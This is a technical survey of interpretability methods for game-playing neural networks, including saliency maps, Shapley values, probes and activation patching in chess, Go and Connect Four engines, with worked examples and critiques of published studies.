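A piece can strongly affect the predicted result while barely affecting the choice of move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a position where Stockfish plays a white bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and rook. White's queen on d1 plays no part in the trap, but removing it would still make White's position much worse, so two older methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, highlight it.

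Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts from Q(s, a), the result the program expects in position s after move a. It turns these values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

where â is the chosen move. After removing a piece to get position s′, it computes the fall in the chosen move's share, ΔP = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). It then leaves out the chosen move, rescales the shares of the others to add up to 1 in each position, and measures how much they have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if nothing has changed. The piece's score is

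S = 2KΔP / (K + ΔP), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

This is the harmonic mean of K and ΔP, so it is low if either is low. Suppose removing a piece lowers the chosen move's share from 0.7 to 0.3, so that ΔP = 0.4. If the other moves keep roughly their old proportions and D = 0.25, then K = 0.8 and S = 0.64 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53. If the removal also changes those proportions substantially and D = 3, then K = 0.25 and S = 0.2 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31.

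White's queen now gets a low score. If removing it lowers Q by the same amount for every move, the shares don't change, so ΔP and S are both 0. A black pawn on c6 also gets a low score, because removing it mainly improves another bishop move, to b4, which makes D large.

The shares depend on the units of Q. If one of two moves is better by a pawn, its share is 0.73 when Q is measured in pawns, but almost exactly 1 when Q is measured in hundredths of a pawn. The formula can also give scores outside the intended range of 0 to 1. If a piece lowers the chosen move's share, ΔP is negative, and with ΔP = −0.5 and K = 0.4 the formula gives S = 4. A program has to treat such pieces separately.

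Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players solved fifteen chess puzzles, each shown either without a map or with one of three kinds:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

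The paper's text describes the maps by Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but by these figures they were far worse. The study is good evidence that SARFA's maps help people and that a badly focused map can hinder them. It is weaker evidence about whether the maps describe the program correctly, because a map that highlights the pieces in the solution also gives people a hint. Most of the chess maps explain Stockfish 10, which combined hand-written evaluation rules with a search, so they do not explain a neural network.

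A second test compared the maps with human judgement. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's scores matched these labels better than the older methods' scores did. The area under its ROC curve was 0.92, meaning a marked piece outscored an unmarked one 92 per cent of the time. Removing a random piece that the experts judged unimportant, or one that SARFA scored as unimportant, did not change this figure.

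An attribution can describe the program accurately and still disagree with experts, as BT4's missed mate in one illustrates. BT4 preferred a pawn capture on g7, and removing White's pawn on g2 cut the probability of that capture from 35.8 to 0.26 per cent. If BT4's move probabilities stand in for P, ΔP is about 0.355. Removing the pawn also raises the mating move's share among the other moves from 45 to 92 per cent, so D is at least 0.58 and K is at most 0.63. This gives the g2 pawn a SARFA score of up to about 0.45. Few experts would mark that pawn as a reason for capturing on g7, so a test against expert labels would count a correct attribution as a mistake.

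SARFA scores only occupied squares, although an open file or an empty escape square can be the whole reason for a move. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces to measure the importance of empty squares. SARFA also removes only one piece at a time, so it ignores combinations of pieces. *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021) is a later attempt to adapt methods like SARFA to chess.

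### Sharing the evaluation among the pieces

Spinnato's Shapley values do take combinations into account, but they explain the evaluation and not the move. Stockfish 17.1 gives its evaluation s in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Spinnato converts it to a winning probability for White:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s))

A position with only the two kings is a draw and scores 0.5. The pieces' values add up to the difference between 0.5 and the probability for the full position.

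On this scale, an extra 300 centipawns raises p from 0.50 to 0.75 in a level position, but only from 0.96 to 0.99 when White is already 900 ahead. The same knight can therefore score a tenth as much in a winning position as in a level one.

Some results match what chess players would expect. In one position, a white rook on b2 scores 0.56 in White's favour, while a black rook hemmed in on b5 scores only 0.32 in Black's. In another, a black queen pinned by a bishop ranks as the worst piece on the board and the bishop as the second best. Spinnato also compares programs this way. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela both evaluate White as better, but Stockfish rates a white rook on f6 much more highly than Black's queen on h8, while Leela gives them similar importance.

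The scores mostly reflect boards other than the current position. The Shapley formula gives each size of the set S the same total weight. With 14 pieces besides the kings, removing one piece from the actual position therefore accounts for 1/14 of the weight in its score, or about 7 per cent. Half of the weight comes from boards on which at most six of the other 13 pieces remain.

In one of Spinnato's examples, Black is winning easily, yet a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because, on several of the boards with other pieces missing, White could give checkmate if the pawn were gone too. A player might learn something from this, but it doesn't explain why Black is winning now. Spinnato warns that a piece's score does not equal the change in evaluation from removing it.

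The number of boards also doubles with every piece. Fourteen pieces give 16,384 boards, which take roughly five minutes and are about the practical limit. The starting position has 30 pieces besides the kings. Spinnato's program samples at most 10,000 boards per position. The study presents chosen examples and does not include a test on learners or measure how often the scores are right.

### Training a network to cope with hidden pieces

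If a network responds unreliably to missing information, one solution is to train it on inputs with information missing. Hammersborg and Strümke did this for chess because they were dissatisfied with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that combines a layer's activation maps into one heatmap. Grad-CAM highlighted sensible squares, but they thought it safe to assume that the pieces it left unmarked also mattered to the network.

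One method places a second network, the masker, in front of a chess network. The masker computes a probability of letting each piece entry through, and a random draw then decides whether the chess network receives the entry or a zero. Training rewards good predictions of the best move and penalises high probabilities of letting entries through, so the masker learns to hide entries the chess network doesn't need. Because training a strong program this way from scratch would take too long, the method trains a new network to copy the move probabilities of an existing one.

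The chess network cannot use an entry that the masker has hidden, but it may still be able to infer what was there. A low score on the maps can therefore mean that a piece is predictable rather than irrelevant, as with the knight on f6. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the king about to be mated had a low score. Hammersborg and Strümke suspected that the network could infer its location because the king and rook stood in a common arrangement. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its score rose considerably.

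The masker also sees the whole board, so its choice of what to hide can carry information. In principle, it could hide a harmless pawn on a7 exactly when a capture on h7 wins, and the chess network could learn this signal. The map would then mark nothing near h7 as important. Hammersborg and Strümke report that their networks seemed to learn "somewhat adversarial representations", and that the training may have obscured information more than it removed it. The guarantee also covers only the new network, which may use different pieces from the network it copies.

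### Saliency methods that play Connect Four

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) hid information at random instead, which prevents a masker from sending signals during training. They chose Connect Four because a player can make a legal move knowing only which cells are occupied. They always showed their networks which cells were empty, but during training they hid the colours of some discs by setting those discs' entries to zero in both colour planes.

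They trained three agents by self-play. One, called FI, had full information. PI-50 trained with anywhere from none to half of the colours hidden, and PI-100 with anywhere from none to all. They then tested each agent with full information against a program that ran a Monte Carlo tree search, and counted how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game it predicted:

| Agent | Wins against 500 simulations | Against 1,000 | Against 2,000 | Perfect moves predicted |
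|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

Hiding colours made the agents weaker, but none of the researchers could beat PI-50. Its play also got steadily worse as they hid more colours at random, so the colours were useful to it. This made a contest possible in which each team consists of a saliency method and a copy of PI-50. A turn goes as follows:

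1. The saliency method receives the full board and scores the discs by their importance for the move PI-50 would make with full information.
2. It reveals the colours of the top-scoring half of the discs, rounded up, and hides the rest.
3. PI-50 chooses a move using only this partial board.
4. The other team does the same with a different saliency method.

Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. DeepShap, guided backpropagation and the Frank–Wolfe method did best, with roughly equal results. DeepShap approximates Shapley values in a backward pass through the network. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. The Frank–Wolfe method searches directly for a small set of discs that preserves the original decision. Plain gradients did worse, as did LRP and DeepTaylor, which pass relevance scores backwards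 through the layers. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest this is because the noisy copies are not valid boards.

A second test used positions where the agent could complete a line of four, because the reason for that move is almost certainly the three discs already in the line. Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 such positions in which the agent gave the winning move a probability of at least 90 per cent, and checked whether each method scored those three discs highest. DeepShap and guided backpropagation again did well.

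Shapley values estimated by sampling did worse than these two, and worse than plain gradients and LRP. This is surprising because the sampling followed the definition closely and used about 26,500 samples to get within 0.01 of the true value with 99 per cent probability. When the sampling hid at most half of the colours, it found at least two of the three discs in at least 75 per cent of positions. When it went on to hide up to all of the colours, the results got worse, even for PI-100, which had trained on boards with no colours.

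The problem lay in the training objective. With almost no colours visible, no move is clearly best, and PI-100's move probabilities became essentially random on many boards. The Shapley formula then averaged this noise together with meaningful differences. Training on partial boards is therefore not enough, because the objective must also give the network a sensible output to learn when few colours are visible. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training it to predict the expected result, which can be close to even, or allowing it to answer "I don't know".

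The two tests also measure different things. The Frank–Wolfe method often found discs that led PI-50 to the right move for a reason other than the winning line. These discs help in the tournament, where only the move counts, but they explain the original decision poorly. The method also allows fractional colours during its search, and PI-50 sometimes chose a different move once these became whole discs again.

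In a more extreme example, Wäldchen and colleagues show the results of methods that search a photograph for the few pixels that keep a classifier's answer at "bird" while random values replace the rest. The selected pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the original picture. A method can thus score perfectly at preserving the output by creating evidence that was not in the input. They also cite several demonstrations that changing only a network's responses to unrealistic inputs can make its saliency maps misleading while its behaviour on real inputs stays the same.

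### Attribution against the rules of check

Chess also has questions with exact answers, such as whether a king is in check. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, sorted 30 million positions from human games into three classes: no check, check and checkmate. They trained a convolutional network that classifies the positions with 99.02 per cent accuracy. For each position, they computed masks of the squares that justify the answer. For checkmate, the mask contains every piece whose removal would end the mate. For no check, it contains every square the opponent controls, because the king stands on none of them.

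They compared these masks with the output of several attribution methods. The table gives the average correlation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no correlation:

| Method | Checkmate | No check |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Input times gradient | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.92 |

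Occlusion had an advantage on checkmates, since both the method and the mask rely on removing one piece at a time. Its near-perfect score still shows that the network's output changes when an essential piece is removed. In one example, Black's queen on h5 mates a king on h3. The four gradient-based methods all highlighted the king and queen but gave low scores to two essential pawns, one guarding an escape square and the other blocking one. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that this more subtle part of the mate is harder to recognise. But given how well occlusion did on average, the fault may lie with the gradient methods rather than the network.

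The results for "no check" are poor at least partly because many of the squares that the opponent controls are empty. With a zero baseline, occlusion, input times gradient and integrated gradients all give an empty square a score of exactly 0, so these methods could not have matched the mask even if the network had used those squares.

The choice of distance also matters. Mücke and Pfahler describe Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, as often closest to the masks for "no check" and "check". For "no check", the largest error on any square averaged 1.004 for its first-layer version, the lowest average reported. But a blank map would have a largest error of exactly 1 on every mask. Mücke and Pfahler give no correlation for this case, and correlation is undefined for a blank map, so the method probably did well by highlighting almost nothing.

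ML2R, a German research centre, describes a similar project in which researchers compared explanations of Connect Four models with explanations known to be correct, but it gives no results.

### What does a high score mean?

Even an accurate map doesn't explain why a piece scored highly. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) investigated this with a network that plays Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get one of its pieces to the far end of the board. All the pieces move the same way, so their scores can't differ because of piece type.

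One of Pálsson's tests removes the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring piece and compares how often the program then wins. Another removes the least important pieces one after another and tracks the effect. If a map is right, the position should survive the loss of many low-scoring pieces. Like the checkmate masks, these tests favour occlusion because they define importance by removal. A further test takes the piece that will make the winning move and checks how highly it scored four moves earlier, two by each player. It doesn't depend on removing anything, but it assumes that the network could already predict the win.

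To find out what the saliency scores depended on, Pálsson then trained a simple model to predict a piece's score from facts that people understand, and computed Shapley values for those facts. If the scores turned out to depend mostly on how far a piece had advanced, for instance, an analyst should not take a high score as a sign of a specific threat. *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, a 2021 paper by Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson on the same game, concludes that the more suitable methods give insight into the importance of different pieces and other knowledge the network has learned.

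### Combining maps from many positions

A saliency map explains one decision, so an analyst who wants to know what a network generally relies on has to combine the maps of many positions. The obvious method is to average the scores on each square. Averaging works well for facts tied to fixed squares but badly for relations between pieces.

Suppose that in each of 1,000 positions the pawn directly in front of White's king has a score of 0.6 and everything else has a score of 0. The king stands on g1 in 500 positions, on c1 in 200, and on each of ten other squares in 30. The averages by square are:

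| Square | Average score |
|---|---|
| g2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| c2 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Each of the ten other squares | 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018 |

Judging by the summary, the network's move seems to depend on g2, slightly on c2 and hardly at all on any other square. If the analyst shifts every map before averaging so that the king is in the same place, the square in front of the king averages 0.6, which makes it clear that the network relies on that square.

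Shifting can hide a pattern just as easily. If the important piece is always a white pawn on a7, about to promote, averaging by square gives 0.6 on a7. Averaging relative to the king spreads the same scores over twelve places, and the largest is again 0.30. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of rule to expect should draw both summaries, and perhaps a third relative to the destination of the chosen move. Near the edge of the board, some relative squares don't exist. A king on h1, for example, has no squares to its right, so each average should include only the positions in which that relative square is on the board.

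Averaging scores over positions can also mislead. A piece that scores +0.4 in half the positions and −0.4 in the other half averages 0, which makes it look irrelevant. Separately averaging the absolute values of the scores shows its influence. If positions without the piece count as zeros, a common piece with small scores can outrank a rare one with large scores, as it did in the covariance pictures of AlphaZero's units.

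An analyst can also add up the scores for each input plane across all squares. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) used integrated gradients to check that newly added input features were useful to a chess network. According to Spinnato, it combined the scores by type of feature across whole datasets. These totals can show that a network uses the plane for opposing bishops, but not which bishop mattered in a given game.

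Clark studied a network for reconnaissance blind chess, in which players don't see the opponent's pieces and learn about them by inspecting small parts of the board. Clark ranked the network's hand-designed input planes by the size of their gradients, averaged over five runs. As a more direct test, Clark also retrained the network without each plane and measured the loss in accuracy. Several of the planes were near duplicates. A network that relies heavily on one of these may lose almost no accuracy when retrained without it, because it can learn to use the duplicate instead. Retraining measures whether a network could do without a plane, so it can disagree with the gradient, which reflects how the existing network uses that plane.

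## Does the network use what an activation map shows?

An activation map can show a clear pattern that has no effect on later layers. A probe can recover information from a layer even if the network doesn't use that information to choose a move. To find out whether a network uses what a map or probe shows, researchers have to change something inside the network or in its training and measure the effect on its play.

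### Are accurately probed concepts important?

Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson compared probe accuracy with importance for Stockfish's evaluation network. They chose five concepts from chess literature and a sixth, having five pawns on dark squares, that should not matter. For each concept, they removed every position containing it from the training data and trained a new network on the rest. This network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data. Its loss of rating points served as the measure of the concept's importance:

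| Concept hidden during training | Fall in Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns are on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are between 3 and 4 points, so the last figure could easily be zero.

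They then trained probes on the second layer of the ordinary network. Across the six concepts, importance correlated with probe accuracy at 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a small neural network. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although hiding the bishop pair lowered the rating twice as much as hiding the knight pair.

The drop in the probe's accuracy on the network trained without the concept was a better guide to importance. With the neural-network probe, the correlation between this drop and importance rose to 0.92. It was only 0.72 when the drop was measured against an untrained network, which is a common baseline.

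These correlations are imprecise because they cover only six concepts. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so 0.69 and 0.73 could be due to chance. The rating loss is also an imperfect measure. Removing all positions in which only one side has a queen also removes whatever else the network could learn from them. And the loss may be small for a concept that rarely comes up, even if the network relies on it heavily when it does.

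A probe can also have low accuracy when the information is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder that compresses a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and rebuilds it with 99.7 per cent accuracy. They used a linear probe to predict from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. As the autoencoder trained, the probe became less accurate, even though the autoencoder got better at rebuilding the queen. The rebuilt board depends only on those 32 numbers, so they must have contained the information in a form that the linear probe could not read.

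### Ablation, steering and patching

Retraining a large network for every concept takes a lot of compute and produces a different network from the one under study. Researchers can instead run the existing network and change some of its activations during the forward pass.

Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, usually zero. This can be misleading if the activation is never zero in practice. Suppose a unit's activation u is always between 4 and 6, and a later unit computes ReLU(3 − u). The later unit is inactive on every real position, but setting u to zero raises its activation to 3. Replacing u with its average avoids the problem here, but this method fails for a unit that is always either 0 or 10, because the average never occurs.

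Lin and colleagues used steering to remove BT4's feature for the pawn on g2. Steering can test a specific prediction about the direction of an effect, but the experimenter has to choose how large a change to make.

Activation patching takes the new values from another run of the same network:

1. Run the network on one board, the base, and record the output.
2. Run it on a second board, the target, and store its activations.
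3. Run the base board again, but overwrite the activations of one component with those stored from the target board. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the outputs for the two original boards.

The component can be one channel, one square in one layer, or any other part of the network. The result is a score:

patching score = (patched − base) / (target − base)

A score of 0 per cent means the patch had no effect, and a score of 100 per cent means it changed the output as much as replacing the whole board would. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100 per cent, and the scores of different components do not have to add up to 100 per cent.

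It matters which board is the base. Suppose two units, A and B, both signal that a stone blocks a certain attack. The network may hold back the attack when either unit gives the signal, or only when both do:

| The network holds back when | Score for A, patching "blocked" into an open board | Score for A, patching "open" into a blocked board |
|---|---|---|
| A or B gives the signal | 100% | 0% |
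| A and B both give the signal | 0% | 100% |

A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a unit that matters, or overlook a backup.

### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the most detailed use of patching on a Go network, examines how Leela Zero judges ladders. A ladder is a chain of capture threats in which the attacker chases a group diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge and dies. The group can escape if it reaches a defender's stone already in its path, called a ladder breaker, so whether to start the chase can depend on a single stone far away.

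Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero receives no input entries that mark ladders. Du built 50 pairs of boards that were identical except that one board in each pair contained a breaker. Black was always the attacker and had the next move. Leela Zero gave the move that continued the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it (mean log probabilities of −0.925 and −3.375).

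Du ran the network on the board without the breaker and patched in activations from the board with it. The network has 40 layers of 256 channels. When Du patched one channel at a time, across all layers at once, 104 of the 256 channels had an effect of less than 1 per cent, so a large part of the network contributes little to this judgement.

Patching channel 118 in just layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9 per cent. The next most influential channel, 244, reached 15.7 per cent. A patch of this kind changes 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers. Applied to the average log probability, the score for channel 118 means

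−0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) ≈ −2.88

or a probability of about 5.6 per cent. The same calculation for channel 244 gives about 27 per cent. If one computed the scores from these probabilities instead of their logarithms, they would be about 94 and 35 per cent. The order of the channels stays the same, but the gap looks smaller, so a patching score means little without its scale.

Channel 118 also carries the answer early. Each layer moves information by at most two points, so in one of Du's examples the breaker cannot affect the ladder move in fewer than four layers. By layer 4, the channel's activations already differ sharply between the two boards.

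### The maps that misled

Du wanted to know whether Leela Zero searches ahead internally, and found a few channels whose activation maps seemed to show it playing out the ladder. Patching showed that these channels had no causal role in the network's judgement of the ladder. An analyst who looked only at the maps could easily have reported that Leela Zero simulates the ladder.

The name "ladder detector" would be wrong for channel 118 too. Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder. The network's move probabilities changed completely, but the activations of channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel seems to indicate whether a stone stands in a certain path, even when no chase could run along it. Other parts of the network must detect whether there is a ladder.

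The patching experiment could not have found those other parts. Every board in Du's 50 pairs contains a ladder, so a unit that only recognises ladders has the same activation on both boards of a pair, and patching it changes nothing. A patching score measures how much a component contributes to the difference in the network's behaviour between two boards, so a component can score 0 and still be essential to behaviour that is the same on both.

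The narrow bottleneck can still be part of a complicated computation. Du traced how channel 118 gets its information using path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. This identified 154 combinations of layer and channel, 41 of them in layer 0. Together they accounted for 31.5 per cent of the ladder effect, or about 40 per cent of what channel 118 carries. Some late layers had the opposite effect, making the network less confident about the ladder move when there was no breaker.

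Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and not by internal search. The answer appears within five layers, which supports this because so few layers leave little room to simulate a long chase one move at a time. The network was also worse at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than those in the study, as one would expect of an imperfect rule. But the ladder breakers were all single stones, and the main analysis covered ladders running in one diagonal direction. Two other researchers found similar early channels for the other directions. None of this work tested whether the network searches in more complicated fights.

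### Information stored away from its square

Passing is a legal move in Go but does not correspond to any point on the board, so Leela Zero's policy head must score it in addition to the 361 points. Du examined the head's weights and found where the network stores the information about passing.

The policy head first combines the 256 channels into two maps of 19 × 19. Its next layer almost only copies these maps to the move scores. One map lines up with the board, but the other is shifted down by one row, which leaves its top row free. The network uses that row to store information about passing.

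Some hidden channels have the same shift. Channels 166 and 24 in the last layer both highlight good moves, but each activation in channel 24 refers to the point directly above it. If an analyst drew channel 24 over a board, it would appear to mark the wrong points as good moves, and its top row would be unrelated to the stones there.

The weights also led to a prediction that does not follow from the rules of Go. The aligned map contributes weakly to the score for passing, and its third row from the bottom contributes more than any other part. A position with many attractive moves on that row should therefore make passing more probable as a side effect. Du constructed such a position and rotated it into four orientations, which are equivalent in Go. The probabilities of ordinary moves were essentially the same in all four, but passing was two to three times as probable when the attractive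 moves were on the third row from the bottom as in the other orientations.

This may hardly affect play if the probability of passing is already tiny. However, it is an unusually good test of the explanation. Du derived the prediction from the weights and confirmed it by changing only the board, so the experiment did not put the hidden layers into an artificial state.

The predicted result of the game is another fact about the whole board. The value head combines the 256 channels into one 19 × 19 map, then computes 256 numbers from it. Six of these numbers raise the predicted result, 49 lower it, and the other 201 have weights that are practically zero. The six and the 49 each take their input from the map in a checkerboard pattern, and the two patterns are offset by one column.

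Researchers usually treat such patterns in photograph networks as noise caused by layers that change the size of the grid. Leela Zero has no such layers, and its value head computes its output from the pattern. In a simplified example, activations of 3 and 1 on two neighbouring points could favour the player to move, while 1 and 3 could favour the opponent. Smoothing the map for display would give 2 and 2 in both cases and erase the difference. The value head's weights are therefore good evidence that the network uses the pattern, but they do not show how or why earlier layers produce it.

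### KataGo and ring-shaped groups

Matched boards can also help locate an error. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program that gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. The program won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games, even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. KataGo's predicted chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

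To look for the source of the error, the researchers compared KataGo's activations on the closed-ring and open-ring boards in each of their three pairs. In the hand-built pair, swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones opens the ring. The swap doesn't change the score, the best next moves, or any stone's liberties or chances of survival, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

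In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board, while the activations in layer 25 were fairly similar. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the pair where the ring was not in danger. They did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the edit made no difference to it, so they were not responding to just any moved stone.

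After the attack became known, KataGo's developers started about 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. On one ring position, the layer 26 channels that differed most between the old version and a retrained one were the same channels that changed when the ring was opened. When whole layers were compared, though, the versions already differed noticeably from about layer 21, so the channels in layer 26 may pass on an error that arises earlier.

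These comparisons are carefully controlled, but the study did not patch the channels, so it doesn't show that they cause the misjudgement. The obvious experiment is to copy the channels from the open-ring board into the closed-ring board and compute the patching score for KataGo's predicted result. A score near 100 per cent would mean that the channels account for the misjudgement, while a score near 0 would mean that they respond to the ring without affecting the evaluation, much like the channels in Leela Zero that seemed to play out the ladder.

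The error may come from double counting. If the network adds up a group's eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone, it may count the same eye twice when the stones form a ring, and so evaluate the group as safe. Testing this would require pairs of positions that vary the number of eyes while keeping the ring closed.

### Does Leela Chess Zero look ahead?

Leela Zero's early answer to the ladder problem does not show whether other game networks compute future moves. Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess without search.

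In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead to the rook move before choosing the knight move, its activations must contain some information about the rook move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be stored on h4, because the policy head scores each move from the final activations on its starting and destination squares.

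The puzzle set started as 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves. One filter removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since a simple rule might be enough to solve them. Another removed those that Leela itself failed, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the right line. This left 22,500.

Patching required a second, altered version of each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes, each affecting one square or one piece's position, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. A random, very different board would have changed most activations at once and revealed little about look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* notes that altered boards are simpler to produce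 for Jenner and colleagues' version of Leela because it receives only the current board.

They then patched one square in one layer at a time, from the altered board into the original, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)). In early layers, the altered square mattered most, as it must, because it is the only difference in the input. In late layers, the destination of the first move mattered most, because the policy head reads it directly. In between, the destination of the third move had a large effect. These are the averages for layer 10:

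| Patched square | Fall in log odds | A probability of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Destination of the third move | 1.88 | 13% |
| Most influential of the 61 other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

The comparison is conservative because the second row uses the largest effect among 61 squares in each puzzle. The "other squares" do not include the altered square or the first move's destination.

### A single attention value

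Leela's attention layers contain 360 heads, and each computes a 64 × 64 table of how strongly every square draws on every other. Jenner and colleagues patched the heads' outputs one at a time. L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 values in its table was the one that brings information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

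Setting only this value to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting all the other 4,095 values to zero had a much smaller effect. A single value can matter this much even though the network computes about 1.5 million attention values for each position. In most puzzles, though, removing the single value lowered the log odds by less, which suggests that the network also passes the information on in other ways.

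Other heads follow the movement of a particular kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They reasoned that Leela might use the rook heads to work out what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they looked at which kind of piece makes the third move and, in the heads for that kind of piece, blocked information flowing out of the move's destination square. They left the connection to the move's starting square intact so the network could still consider the move. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

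Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination. It computes a score for each square y,

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y is the list of activations on square y, h_t is the list on the first move's destination, and U and V are tables of weights that training adjusts. The square with the highest score is the probe's answer. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

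The gap between 92 and 15 per cent probably overstates how much Leela's training contributes to the probe's accuracy. An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat, and in a puzzle with forced replies, the third move may be fairly predictable from the first. A probe fitted to the weaker version of Leela would be a more informative comparison, because that network can play chess but fails these puzzles.

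### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

The patching results show that information stored on the third move's destination square affects Leela's choice in these puzzles. It is less certain that this information represents a future move. In the example, a rook on h4 could attack the enemy king if a pawn left the h-file. A network could learn to value the knight move whenever this arrangement occurs, without representing a sequence of moves. Such a pattern detector might also store its result on h4 and use the rook heads.

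A single memorised pattern is unlikely to explain these results, because the effect appears across many puzzles, in heads that match the piece making the third move, and the probe can recover where that piece will land. But a large collection of patterns could produce much of this. A more direct test would replace the representation of the third move with that of another move and check whether Leela switched to a first move that prepares the new one. In a similar test on Othello-GPT, editing the network's internal board changed its predicted moves to suit the edited board.

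The choice of puzzles matters too. In 83 per cent of them, the second move captures on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. Many of the puzzles are therefore sacrifices like the knight move to g6. Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects when the first two moves ended on different squares, so some of the components may specialise in sacrifices. They also found that the second move's destination was not comparably important on its own. They suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that suppressing the best reply does not make the first move look worse.

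Their evidence supports the conclusion that in many difficult tactical positions, Leela's choice depends on information about a move two turns later. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or that it compares several lines as a search program does, and they do not describe the algorithm step by step.

This information does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move keeps only some residual probability. Disrupting the look-ahead components should lower that probability if look-ahead still works but is overridden, and should make little difference if look-ahead has failed. The paper concludes that learned priors, meaning the network's general preferences among moves, override the look-ahead.

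Log odds suit this test because they can register changes at low probabilities. A fall from 5 to 1 per cent lowers the log odds by 1.65, as much as a fall from 50 to 16 per cent. The result also limits what an analyst can infer from a map of future moves. A network may represent the winning line, and that line may affect the probabilities, while another move still has the highest probability.

### Can patching create the effect it measures?

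A patched run combines activations from two boards in a way that perhaps no single board could produce. In the ladder experiment, channel 118 indicates that a breaker is present while other channels still represent a board without one. This contradiction never occurred in training, so the network's response to it may be as arbitrary as its response to an input containing half a bishop.

In a made-up network, let a and b be two units that are both 0 without a breaker and both 1 with it, and let the output be

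f = b + 0.8 · ReLU(a − b)

On every real board a equals b, so the second term is 0 and the output depends only on b. Patching gives a different impression:

| Run | a | b | f | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board without a breaker | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Board with a breaker | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| First board, a patched | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| First board, b patched | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

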